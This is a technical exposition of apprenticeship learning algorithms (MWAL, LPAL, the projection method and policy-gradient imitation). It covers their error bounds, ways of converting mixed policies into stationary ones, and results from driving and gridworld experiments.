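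4. Adding up the rounds and inserting the chosen β shows that the average of Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ exceeds the average of xᵢ by at most √(2 ln k / T) + ln k / T.
5. The average of xᵢ is the mixed policy's own rescaled lead on i. Undoing the rescaling multiplies the gap by 4/(1 − γ), so the smallest lead falls short of v* by at most 4/(1 − γ) times the expression in step 4.

The opponent in this proof only has to do nearly as well over the whole game as the best fixed weights would have done. Researchers call the shortfall regret. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) extends the argument to an apprentice that improves its policy gradually instead of planning from scratch in each round. The total error then consists of the policy player's regret, the regret of the player who chooses the reward, and the error from having finitely many recordings.

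In practice planning is approximate and the expert's basis values are estimates. Syed and Schapire guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π_A) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε,

where the total error is

ε = 3ε′ + ε_P + 2ε_F + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1 − γ).

Here ε_P is how far each round's policy may fall short of the best one, ε_F is the error in computing its basis values, ε_H comes from cutting the recordings short, and ε_R is the representation error. Of the three copies of ε′, two allow for bad luck in the recordings and one for stopping after a finite number of rounds. The number of recordings must satisfy the formula given earlier, and the number of rounds must be at least

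T = 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²).

For k = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 0.5, this is about 1,250. Even if all the other errors are zero, ε is 1.5, which exceeds the game value of 1.4. The theorem would therefore guarantee only that the apprentice is at most 0.1 worse than the expert, although the apprentice does 1.24 better in the actual run with exact basis values.

The constant in the formula also appears to be too small. Syed's version of the proof divides by 1 − γ when it undoes the rescaling but leaves out the factor of 4 in step 5. Because the error shrinks as 1/√T, restoring the factor multiplies the number of rounds by 16, to about 20,000, but doesn't change how that number depends on k, γ and ε′.

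The algorithm's main computational advantage is that its bound grows only with ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound for matching grows with k ln k and the Frank–Wolfe bound with k. The table compares the algorithm's bound with the Frank–Wolfe bound for an error of 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The Frank–Wolfe bound is adjusted to basis rewards between −1 and 1 so that both bounds assume the same range.

| Number of basis rewards | Matching, Frank–Wolfe bound | MWAL, published formula | MWAL, factor restored |
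| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12,800 | 1,250 | 20,000 |
| 64 | 410,000 | 7,500 | 120,000 |
| 1,000 | 6,400,000 | 12,400 | 199,000 |

The corrected formula gives more rounds than matching needs when there are two basis rewards, but about a thirtieth as many when there are a thousand. Matching measures error by straight-line distance, which adds up the squared gaps on all k basis values, while MWAL only has to find the basis reward with the worst gap. That reward's weight starts at 1/k, and repeated multiplication can make it large in a number of rounds that grows with ln k.

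Both methods do about the same work in each round, solving one planning problem and evaluating one policy. The round counts are upper bounds, so they don't show which method is faster on a particular problem.

The number of recordings also limits the accuracy, and more rounds can't make up for having too few. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) place Syed and Schapire's result among those whose error shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving the error takes four times as many recordings. They study a related game in which the reward is also a weighted sum, but the policy player earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. They prove that the error in this game shrinks in proportion to the number of recordings, so halving it takes twice as many.

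The faster rate, though, applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the apprentice's, not to the difference in their values. In general, a divergence of size d guarantees only that the values differ by at most order √d, so the bound on values returns to the square-root rate. The faster result also allows weights of either sign, so the goal there is to imitate the expert, and the result doesn't give a faster way to do better than the expert.

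An apprentice can collect its recordings as it learns instead of all in advance. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) study the same kind of game in *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning*, for an agent that maximises long-run average reward without discounting. One of their two methods asks the expert for two new trajectories in each round. Each round's estimates are rough but right on average.

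### Driving with a fast expert, a bad expert and no expert

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection method in their driving simulator, a three-lane highway with random traffic. They used the three basis rewards described earlier, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The fast expert drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions. The bad expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

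| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Departures from the road per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The comparison doesn't require true weights, which nobody specified in this test. In both cases MWAL's apprentice did at least as well as its expert on every line of the table, so it was better under any weights that are all positive. The test is small, with one simulator and three basis rewards that the researchers designed themselves, and they don't report how much the results varied.

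The theory fully explains the result for the bad expert, a driver who did poorly on all three basis rewards. The apprentice could beat that driver on all three, so the game value was positive.

The result for the fast expert is more puzzling. This expert already drives at top speed, so no apprentice can beat it on speed, and the game value is exactly zero. Copying the expert would also have achieved the maximin objective, yet MWAL's apprentice had less than half as many collisions. One reason may be that the algorithm never reduces a weight to zero. As long as the collision reward has some weight, the planner will choose the safest of the policies that drive at top speed.

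Syed and colleagues found the same pattern with three more experts, each optimal on one basis reward and mediocre on the other two. The game value is zero for all of them. When the true reward was the one on which the expert was optimal, the MWAL apprentice's policy had exactly the same value as the expert's. Syed and colleagues then averaged the policies' values over 10,000 random sets of weights.

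| Expert | Expert's average value | MWAL apprentice's average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best at speed | 8.25 | 9.83 |
| Best at avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 |
| Best at staying on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 |

The theory assumes that the weights sum to one, but the random weights can't have done so. The largest possible basis values were 10 for speed and 5 for each of the others, so with evenly drawn weights that sum to one, no policy could average more than 6.67. The scale of the weights affects the size of the gaps between policies, but not which policy is better under a given set of weights.

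Syed proved that, under certain conditions, multiplicative weights break ties among policies with the same smallest lead by finding the one with the largest second-smallest lead, then the largest third-smallest, and so on. He speculated that this is why MWAL did so well. The guarantee alone does not ensure any lead when v* is zero.

### Learning without demonstrations

The last row of the first driving table comes from a version of MWAL that uses no expert. It sets the expert's basis values to zero, so the apprentice maximises its smallest basis value instead of its smallest lead. The guarantee becomes V(π_A) ≥ v* − ε, where v* is now the largest value the apprentice can guarantee whatever the positive weights are. In the running example, this version always chooses C, which has basis values (6, 6) and a guaranteed value of 6.

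In the simulator, this apprentice drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road. Syed and Schapire call this the best policy for the worst-case reward, but several policies tie for best. The speed reward is 1/2 per step even at the lowest speed, and the other two rewards never exceed 1/2, so a slow driver who never hits anything has the same smallest basis value as a medium-speed one. The algorithm again chose well among tied policies.

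Without an expert, the zero point of each basis reward matters, because an added constant no longer cancels out of a lead. If the designer of the running example adds 1 to the first basis reward at every step, each policy's first basis value rises by 10. Always B then has basis values (10, 10) and always C has (16, 6), so the apprentice switches from C to B. The designer therefore has to choose what counts as zero speed or zero safety, as well as the units.

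### Where the lead comes from

One objection is that the improvement comes from the designer rather than the expert, because the designer told the apprentice that speed is good and collisions are bad. The driving results support this objection. MWAL produced the same speed, collisions and road departures with the bad expert's demonstrations as with no expert, so those demonstrations taught it nothing useful. Syed and Schapire write that when v* is positive, the apprentice "to some extent ignores the expert".

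Syed and colleagues describe the extra v* in the guarantee as "a kind of insurance against bad experts". The comparison is fair, because the designer usually can't tell in advance how good the expert is. If the expert is optimal, the apprentice loses at most the error ε, and if the expert is poor, the apprentice gains v*. This protection has no downside only if the assumed signs of the weights are right.

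Knowing only the signs of the weights also doesn't replace a good expert. Suppose that the true weights in the running example are (0.1, 0.9) and the expert is the one at (3, 8), which is worth 7.5. The no-expert apprentice takes C every time and is worth 6. The maximin apprentice that has seen this expert matches it, because any other policy would do worse than the expert on at least one basis value. The demonstrations show how much of the first basis reward the expert was willing to give up for the second, and the signs don't include that information.

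But an expert's strengths can also hold the apprentice back. With the fast expert, MWAL's apprentice still hit another car every two seconds, whereas with the bad expert or no expert it hit none. Syed explains that the apprentice could not slow down because the true reward might depend on speed alone, and then any slower driver would do worse than the expert. Few designers believe that only speed matters in driving, and those who don't can rule out that possibility by replacing the speed reward with an average of the speed and safety rewards. Any positive weights then give safety some weight.

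## Choosing the policy the apprentice will run

Abbeel and Ng's matching methods return every policy they tried while trying to match the expert's basis values, and MWAL returns one policy per round, all with equal probability. Because neither produces a single policy, the designer still has to decide what the apprentice will do.

### Why no policy on the list stands out

Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that some policy on the max-margin method's list comes within ε of the expert. Which policy does so depends on the unknown weights. In the running example, starting from "always D" produces the list D, C, B. The table gives the value of each policy under three sets of weights, which can be positive or negative.

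| True weights | Expert | Always D | Always C | Always B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 4.1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| (0.2, −0.8) | −3.2 | 0 | −3.6 | −8 |

In each row, exactly one policy does at least as well as the expert, and it is a different policy each time. If the weights are positive, only the first row is possible, so C is safe. But whether the list includes a safe policy depends on the starting policy. Starting from "always A" produces the list A, B, D, and each of these does worse than the expert under some positive weights. Under the weights (0.1, 0.9), A is worth 1 and the expert 4.9. Under (0.9, 0.1), B is worth 1 and the expert 4.1. D is worth 0 under both.

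Running the best policy for the last weights is a mistake, even though inverse reinforcement learning usually means inferring a reward and then planning for it. That policy corrects the mix's remaining error when the apprentice adds a little of it, but it may be terrible by itself. With a tolerance of 0.1, the projection method stops after two iterations with weights (−0.054, −0.045). Both are negative, so the best policy for them is D, which does nothing. With a tolerance of 0.05, the method runs for one more iteration and ends with weights (−0.011, 0.009), for which the best policy is B.

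MWAL's last policy is no safer in this example. In the later rounds of the long run described earlier, the algorithm chooses C nine times out of ten and B otherwise. If it stops on B, the apprentice's first basis value is 4 below the expert's.

The last policy is good enough in one special case. Syed considers the policy that makes the smallest lead as large as possible, then makes the second smallest as large as possible, and so on. If no two of this policy's leads are equal, the last policy eventually achieves the game value. The running example fails this test because both leads are 1.4. It would pass if the designer instead listed the first basis reward and the average of the original two, since C's leads would then be 2 and 1.5. However, a designer can't easily check the condition in advance, and it fails whenever the apprentice has to mix policies to reach the game value.

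### Inspecting the list or finding the nearest mix

Abbeel and Ng's first suggestion is that the designer test the policies and pick an acceptable one. To limit the work, they use Carathéodory's theorem, which implies that a mix of any number of policies has the same basis values as a mix of at most k + 1 of them. The reason is simple:

1. Suppose that a mix contains more than k + 1 policies. A change in the probabilities must keep their sum at one and leave the k basis values alone, which makes k + 1 linear conditions.
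2. There are more probabilities than conditions, so some non-zero change satisfies them all.
3. Push the probabilities in that direction until one of them reaches zero, and drop that policy. Repeat until k + 1 policies are left.

With k basis rewards, the mix nearest the expert can be reduced to at most k + 1 policies whose weighted average is still within ε of the expert. For any reward weights, at least one of these policies is at least as good as the average. In Abbeel and Ng's driving test, which had 15 basis rewards, the designer would have had to watch at most 16 policies instead of about 30.

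The shorter list may omit the policy the designer would like best. In the running example, an even mix of A, B, C and D has basis values (4, 4). Changing their probabilities in the proportions −0.6, −0.6, +1 and +0.2 leaves these values unchanged. Continuing this change until A and B reach zero leaves C with probability 2/3 and D with 1/3. Reversing it until C reaches zero leaves A and B with 0.4 each and D with 0.2. Both short lists satisfy the theorem, but only the first contains C, the only policy that beats the expert under all positive weights. A designer who hopes to beat the expert should therefore look at the whole list if time allows.

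Abbeel and Ng's alternative needs no human judge. It finds the probabilities λⱼ that minimise

‖μ_E − Σⱼ λⱼμⱼ‖², with every λⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ λⱼ = 1,

where μⱼ contains the basis values of the j-th policy. This is a quadratic program, which the designer solves once at the end. The apprentice then draws a policy with these probabilities. Syed considers the need for a quadratic program one of the projection method's main drawbacks, but the method can do without it. Its running mix is already within ε of the expert when it stops, and the program only brings the mix closer. After two iterations in the running example, it reduces the distance from 0.070 to zero.

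Syed also proposes a method that needs no quadratic program, which he calls the Blackwell algorithm after David Blackwell's theorem about repeated games with several payoffs. In each round, the weights point from the plain average of all the policies found so far to the expert. The final mix gives every round's policy the same probability. After T rounds, the mix's distance from the expert is at most √k/((1 − γ)√T), so 20,000 rounds are enough for a distance of 0.1 in the running example, a quarter as many as under the Frank–Wolfe bound.

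The actual run is much shorter. Starting from "always D", Syed's algorithm finds C, then alternates between B and A, and after nine policies its basis values are (4, 5.11). The projection method gets closer with only three policies because it can choose each policy's share. The two mixes also behave very differently, since Syed's uses A or B in seven cases out of nine, while the projection method's mostly uses C.

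### One draw for the whole run

A mixed policy has the right basis values on average, but any particular apprentice follows only one of its components. For example, the mix that matches the expert exactly chooses C with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/10 and D with probability 7/30. Under equal weights, the expert and the mix both have an expected discounted total of 4.5. The expert chooses afresh at every step, so its total varies little from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.57. The apprentice keeps the component it draws, so almost one apprentice in four takes D forever. Its total is 6 under C, 5 under B and 0 under D, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

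The maximin mix, which picks C with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, has the same problem. If the true weights are (0.9, 0.1), the mix is worth 5.5 on average, 1.4 more than the expert, but one apprentice in ten draws B and earns only 1.

Syed calls the draw a "lottery" and points out that the guarantees for mixed policies hold only in expectation over its outcome. This matters less if the apprentice draws often. A delivery robot that draws a new policy every morning will average out the good and bad days, but a machine that starts only once keeps the policy it draws, even if it is a bad one. Syed also objects that it is hard to describe what a mix of very different policies does.

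Storage is another problem. For 64 basis rewards, MWAL's published formula gives about 7,500 rounds at the error used earlier. On the 128 by 128 grid, that means storing up to 7,500 policies with 16,384 actions each, or about 120 million actions.

The same difficulties arise in constrained MDPs, where an agent maximises one reward while keeping its totals of other rewards above set thresholds. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) lists storing every intermediate policy and sampling repeatedly as the two practical drawbacks of mixed policies. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) adds that the guarantees for mixed policies hold only on average over the random draw of a policy. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue that in safety-critical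 uses, the deployed policy itself should perform well and meet the constraints. All three papers develop algorithms whose final policy is good enough to use. On a synthetic problem, Tran and colleagues' regularised method settled down, while the version without regularisation oscillated more, much as MWAL keeps switching between C and B. An apprentice with a full model of its environment can instead convert the mixed policy afterwards, which is simpler.

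### Turning a mixed policy into a stationary one

An example environment has two states and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent starts in the first state, where it can stay or leave. Once it leaves, it remains in the second state permanently. One policy always stays, another leaves immediately, and a mixed policy picks one of these two, each with probability 1/2.

Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures and computing action probabilities from the result gives a single policy with the same value as the mixed policy, as *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) also explains. This works because a policy's value is a linear function of its occupancy measure. The value is not, in general, linear in the action probabilities, so averaging those instead can give a different value. Here, an agent that stays with probability 1/2 at each step leaves much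 too soon. Its expected discounted time in the first state is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, compared with 5.5 under the mixed policy, which is the average of 10 for the policy that stays and 1 for the policy that leaves.

| | First state, stay | First state, leave | Second state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always stay | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Even mix | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

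In the first state, staying accounts for 5 of the 5.5 expected discounted steps, so the equivalent stationary policy stays with probability 5/5.5 = 10/11. The policy that always stays has ten times the influence there because it spends ten times as long there.

The same calculation works for any mixed policy. The proof uses the flow constraints, which every occupancy measure x must satisfy:

Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

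Here α(s) is the chance of starting in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the chance of moving to s after taking a′ in s′, and the sum on the right covers all s′ and a′. The expected discounted time in a state equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states. For the even mix in the first state, this gives 5 + 0.5 = 1 + 0.9 × 5.

Syed and colleagues prove the result in essentially these steps:

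1. Take any x that satisfies the flow constraints, and let π(a | s) = x(s, a)/Σ_b x(s, b). Multiplying the flow constraint for s by π(a | s) gives x(s, a) = π(a | s)[α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)].
2. Let y be the true occupancy measure of π. It satisfies the same equations, because the agent takes a in a fraction π(a | s) of its visits to s.
3. The difference d = x − y therefore satisfies d(s, a) = γ π(a | s) Σ d(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′). Take absolute values and add up over all states and actions. The probabilities sum to one, so the total of |d| is at most γ times itself. As γ is less than one, the total must be zero. Hence x is the occupancy measure of π.
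4. Now take a mixed policy that draws πⱼ with probability λⱼ, and let xⱼ be the occupancy measure of πⱼ. The average x̄ = Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ satisfies the flow constraints, because they are linear and the λⱼ sum to one. By step 3, the stationary policy x̄(s, a)/Σ_b x̄(s, b) has exactly this occupancy measure.

The stationary policy therefore has the same value as the mixed policy under any reward that depends on the state and action, including rewards outside the basis. The conversion doesn't use the weights.

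The division in the last step fails for a state that no policy in the mix reaches. The new policy can take any action there, since it never reaches that state either. *Cross apprenticeship learning framework* (2022) notes that a state's occupancy is at least its starting probability, so the problem can't arise if the agent could start in any state.

The equivalence holds only for discounted totals with the same discount factor. In the two-state environment, the equivalent policy stays with probability 1/(2 − γ), which is 10/11 for γ = 0.9 and 100/101 for γ = 0.99. As γ approaches one, this policy approaches the one that never leaves, which is not equivalent to an even mix. *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards* (1996) gives undiscounted problems in which a particular non-stationary policy has no stationary equivalent.

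Converting the mixed policy to a stationary one also changes individual runs. After 50 steps, half of the apprentices with the mixed policy are still in the first state, compared with fewer than 1% of those with the stationary policy. If the first state gives a reward of 1 per step, both policies have a value of 5.5, but the standard deviation of the discounted total is 4.5 for the mixed policy and 2.8 for the stationary one. In the one-state running example, the conversion replaces the single draw with a fresh draw at every step, which reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly, including its spread.

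However, a stationary policy's returns can vary more between runs than a mixed policy's. Suppose a task has two steps, and one policy earns 0.9 at the first step and nothing at the second. The other earns nothing at the first step and 1 at the second, which discounting reduces to 0.9. An even mix picks one of these policies at the start of each run and keeps to it, so every run earns 0.9. The equivalent stationary policy chooses separately at each step, so a quarter of its runs earn nothing and a quarter earn 1.8. When a good plan needs consistent choices, a mixed policy at least follows one plan throughout each run.

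In tasks with a fixed number of steps, any policy that randomizes at every step can also be replaced by a single random draw among deterministic policies. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) proves that the two have the same occupancy measure. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* gives conditions for a similar result when rewards are summed without discounting.

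Syed and colleagues built the conversion into MWAL and called the result MWAL-Dual. In each round, MWAL-Dual finds the best policy for the current weights by solving a linear program over occupancy measures. At the end, it averages the occupancy measures from all rounds and divides as above to get a stationary policy. This policy has the same value as the mix it replaces, so the guarantee is unchanged.

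The same conversion works on the output of Abbeel and Ng's methods. It doesn't require linear programming either, since you can find the occupancy measure of a known policy by solving a system of linear equations.

### Solving for the policy directly

Once the flow constraints describe every stationary policy, the apprentice no longer needs a list of policies. In their 2004 paper, Abbeel and Ng suggested looking for an algorithm that directly constrains how often the apprentice visits each state and takes each action. They expected exact solutions to be feasible only for small problems. In 2008, Syed and colleagues introduced such an algorithm, Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL).

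Its variables are the occupancy x(s, a) of every state-action pair and one more number, z, for the smallest lead over the expert. The program maximises z subject to

- z ≤ Σ Rᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − V̂ᵢ for every basis reward i, where V̂ᵢ is the expert's estimated basis value;
- the flow constraints for every state;
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The sum in the first constraint is the apprentice's basis value, so z can't exceed the apprentice's lead on any basis reward. Maximising z therefore solves the maximin objective. The apprentice then takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σ_b x(s, b).

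For the running example, the flow constraint reduces to x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D = 10, and the other two constraints are

z ≤ x_A + 0.6x_C − 4 and z ≤ x_B + 0.6x_C − 5.

Adding 0.4 times the first to 0.6 times the second gives

z ≤ 0.4x_A + 0.6x_B + 0.6x_C − 4.6 ≤ 0.6 × 10 − 4.6 = 1.4.

To reach 1.4, the apprentice must never use A or D, and both original constraints must hold with equality. This happens only when x_B = 1 and x_C = 9. The apprentice therefore takes C with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1 at every step, which gives it a lead of 1.4 on both basis rewards. MWAL needed 1,250 rounds to reach 1.24. The multipliers 0.4 and 0.6 are the opponent's weights from the game, and most solvers return them with the solution.

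If each estimated basis value is within ε of the truth, LPAL guarantees

V(π_A) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − 2ε.

One ε allows for a solution that appears up to ε worse than it should because the estimates are too high. The other allows for the difference between the estimated and true lead of the policy the program chooses. If the solver finds the exact optimum, no term is needed for stopping early or for imperfect planning. Estimates from data that are not genuine trajectories can have large errors, which caused LPAL to fail in Doko and colleagues' two-state environment.

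The program is far smaller than the game matrix. On the 128 by 128 grid with 64 regions, it has 65,537 variables and 16,448 constraints, not counting the non-negativity conditions.

The resulting policy can also be simple, with few states where the apprentice randomizes. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of non-zero occupancies is at most the number of states plus k − 1. If the apprentice visits every state, it therefore randomizes in at most k − 1 of them. On this grid that is at most 63 of the 16,384 squares, while a converted MWAL mix may randomize wherever its components disagree. Interior-point solvers need an extra step to find such a corner.

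### Running times

Syed and colleagues compared LPAL with three versions of MWAL on square grids like Abbeel and Ng's. Two use standard planners. One uses value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of how good each state is until the estimates settle, and the other uses policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The third version is MWAL-Dual.

The expert was optimal, and every algorithm had its exact basis values. The researchers measured how long each algorithm took to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's, averaged over ten trials on an ordinary desktop computer. The first table gives the times in seconds for grids with 64 regions.

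| Grid | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 × 16 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 32 × 32 | 27 | 15 | 247 | 2.8 |
| 64 × 64 | 114 | 85 | 3,652 | 31 |
| 128 × 128 | 406 | 308 | 4,953 | 80 |
| 256 × 256 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

LPAL was the fastest on every grid. On the largest, it took about ten minutes, while MWAL with policy iteration took 24 minutes and MWAL-Dual took more than eight hours. Syed and colleagues suspect that MWAL-Dual is slow only because it restarts the solver from scratch in every round.

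They describe LPAL as up to two orders of magnitude faster than existing methods. With 64 regions, it was only 2.5 to 7 times faster than the best version of MWAL. The large ratios come from tests with many basis rewards, such as these on a 48 by 48 grid, with times again in seconds.

| Regions | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
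| 256 | 244 | 150 | 816 | 17 |
| 576 | 575 | 352 | 847 | 16 |
| 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |

The running time of the first two versions of MWAL grows almost in proportion to the number of regions, because they evaluate each new policy separately on every basis reward. MWAL-Dual obtains all the basis values from one occupancy measure, so its running time rises by less than half. The other versions could also use an occupancy measure this way, with any planner.

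LPAL ran faster when each square was its own region. Syed and colleagues suggest that the extra constraints made the program easier to solve.

If anything, the timing comparison favours MWAL, because knowing when a policy has reached 95% of the expert's value requires the true weights. A real apprentice would have to keep going for a number of rounds fixed in advance. The tests don't measure whether an apprentice can do better than the expert. With one basis reward per region, no policy can exceed the expert on every basis value, so LPAL's solution must match the expert on all of them.

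### Ties between equally safe policies

LPAL's main weakness appeared in the driving simulator, where it improved on the experts much less than MWAL did. Syed and colleagues tested it on the three specialist experts they had used for MWAL. Like MWAL, it equalled each expert on that expert's best basis reward. With random weights, LPAL's apprentice averaged 8.84 with the expert that was best at speed, 7.26 with the one best at avoiding collisions and 8.12 with the one best at staying on the road. All three averages were better than the expert's, but the improvements were only 28% to 39% of MWAL's.

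The two algorithms have the same guarantee, but it applies equally to all policies that tie on the maximin objective. MWAL tends to find a good policy among them, whereas LPAL's objective gives them all the same value. Syed and colleagues therefore recommend MWAL when the expert may be far from optimal, and LPAL when the problem has many states or basis rewards, or when the designer wants a simple policy.

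A designer could keep LPAL and break ties with a second linear program, which maximises the sum of the leads while keeping each one at or above the largest z from the first program. In the earlier case where the designer lists the second basis reward and its negative, the first program may return a policy that only matches the expert's (4, 5). In the second program, the leads on the second basis reward and its negative sum to zero, so the program maximises only the lead on the first basis reward and returns the better policy at (6.67, 5).

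Maximising the sum of the leads again makes the result depend on the units of the basis rewards. A designer could instead raise the second-smallest lead as far as possible, then the third-smallest, and so on. Syed describes a sequence of linear programs by Miltersen and Sorensen that does this for games with an explicit matrix, and the designer could apply the same idea to occupancy measures.

Syed and colleagues didn't test a second linear program, so we can't tell from their results how much of MWAL's advantage in the driving simulator it would recover. The added running time would probably be acceptable. If the second program took as long as the first, LPAL would still have been the fastest method in all their gridworld tests.

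## Large state spaces and unknown dynamics

The exact algorithms for matching and for the maximin objective suit small environments with known transition probabilities. Abbeel and Ng's methods and MWAL solve a complete planning problem in every round, LPAL needs a variable for every state-action pair, and all of them use the transition probabilities.

A car with realistic sensors meets none of the three requirements. In one simulator described below, the driver receives 610 readings at a time. Even if each reading had only two values, there would be about 10¹⁸³ combinations, far too many to list in a linear program. An approximate planner helps only partly, because it still has to run in every round and its errors weaken the guarantee.

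### A pessimistic model from the expert's recordings

Syed and Schapire's 2007 paper includes a sketch of how to manage without the transition probabilities. The recordings contain more than basis totals, since every step also shows which state followed a certain action. The apprentice can use this to build a model:

1. List the state-action pairs that occur often enough in the recordings to estimate their next-state probabilities.
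2. Give these pairs their estimated probabilities.
3. Send every other pair to an artificial dead state, which the agent never leaves and where every basis reward takes its lowest possible value.
4. Run MWAL in this model.

No outcome is worse than the dead state when the weights are positive. A policy's value in the model is therefore at most its real value, apart from estimation errors. The expert rarely uses a state-action pair that is missing from the list, so the expert's value in the model is close to its real value. So a policy that beats the expert in the model also beats it in reality, up to a small error.

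The drawback is that the apprentice can only recombine what the expert did. In the running example, the expert never takes A, so the model sends A to the dead state. This does no harm, because the maximin policy uses only B and C and keeps its lead of 1.4. But if the expert uses the earlier mix of A, B and D, which has the same basis values, the model sends C to the dead state instead. The apprentice's best policy is then to take A 45% of the time and B 55%, and its guaranteed lead falls to 0.5.

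The method also doesn't help with large state spaces, since every useful pair has to occur several times in the recordings.

Abbeel and Ng had earlier proposed letting the apprentice gather some of the data itself, a method summarised in the blog post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*. The apprentice fits a model to data from a human operator, finds the best policy for that model and tries it. If the policy works badly, the apprentice adds the new experience to the data and repeats the process. Abbeel and Ng proved that this method reaches nearly human performance under certain assumptions about the environment. However, someone has to judge whether each policy works well, which is difficult when nobody can write down the reward.

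### Following the gradient

Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, gave up solving planning problems altogether. Their policy is a formula, such as a neural network, with adjustable parameters θ. The objective is the expert's largest lead over this policy under any allowed weights, which the apprentice tries to make small:

max over allowed w of w·(μ_E − μ(θ)),

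where μ(θ) contains the policy's basis values. Their basic algorithm, IM-REINFORCE, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and average its basis totals to estimate μ(θ).
2. Find the worst weights for this policy. As in the earlier methods, these point from μ(θ) towards μ_E or, if the weights must be positive, put everything on the smallest lead.
3. Estimate how the policy's value under these weights changes with θ.
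4. Move θ a small step in the direction that increases this value.

The third step uses the policy gradient formula,

∇V_w(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q_w(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where Q_w(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. The formula raises the probability of actions that lead to more reward than the alternatives. It contains no transition probabilities, and the apprentice can estimate Q_w by adding up the rewards in the rest of each run.

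Suppose the apprentice in the running example starts by taking all four actions equally often. Its basis values are (4, 4), so its leads over the expert are 0 and −1, and the worst weights are (0, 1). Suppose also that the policy gives each action a score and takes it with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The gradient is then 1.5 for B, 0.5 for C, and −1 for A and D. A step of 0.1 times the gradient raises the probability of B to 29% and of C to 26%, and lowers those of A and D to 22% each. The smallest lead rises from −1 to −0.54.

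These weights make the apprentice cycle between A and B if it always chooses the best policy, but taking small steps avoids this. This one-state problem also has no inferior local optimum where small steps could stop. With many states, the value is a complicated function of θ, and Ho and colleagues guarantee only a local optimum.

On 64 by 64 gridworlds with positive weights, IM-REINFORCE reached at least 98% of the performance of LPAL, which finds the global optimum, with a similar number of recordings. On a grid with 65,536 states, IM-REINFORCE took about 4 minutes and LPAL took 10 on average. This version of IM-REINFORCE computed its gradients exactly from the transition probabilities, so the test measures the loss from local optima but not from noisy estimates.

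The noise was serious. A second algorithm, IM-TRPO, adapts trust region policy optimization, which limits how far the action probabilities can move in one step. As the policy changes within a step, IM-TRPO predicts the new basis values by reweighting the runs it already has, then recomputes the worst weights from those predictions, without extra simulation. An iteration took 8 to 9 seconds, the same as ordinary trust region optimization with a known reward.

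In one test, the apprentice moved around a plane to catch or avoid coloured targets, using between 27 and 102 sensor readings. IM-TRPO came very close to the expert with every number of readings, while IM-REINFORCE learned much more slowly. The highway simulator, with 610 readings, was harder. The table compares the human demonstrations with IM-TRPO and with CIOC, an inverse reinforcement learning method that was given the full state and an exact model of the environment.

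| Style | Average speed in km/h (human / CIOC / IM-TRPO) | Seconds behind other cars | Seconds in front of other cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | 158.2 / 158.1 / 147.8 | 3.5 / 3.5 / 4.2 | 16.7 / 12.5 / 9.2 |
| Evasive | 149.5 / 150.1 / 110.4 | 4.5 / 7.2 / 4.6 | 2.8 / 3.7 / 3.9 |
| Tailgater | 115.3 / 97.5 / 97.6 | 99.5 / 111.0 / 71.4 | 7.0 / 0.0 / 12.3 |

Ho and colleagues say the learned driving resembles the demonstrations in appearance and in these statistics. That is generous for the evasive style, where the apprentice drove 26% slower than the human. Still, the apprentice learned three recognisable styles from partial observations, in an environment where none of the exact algorithms could run.

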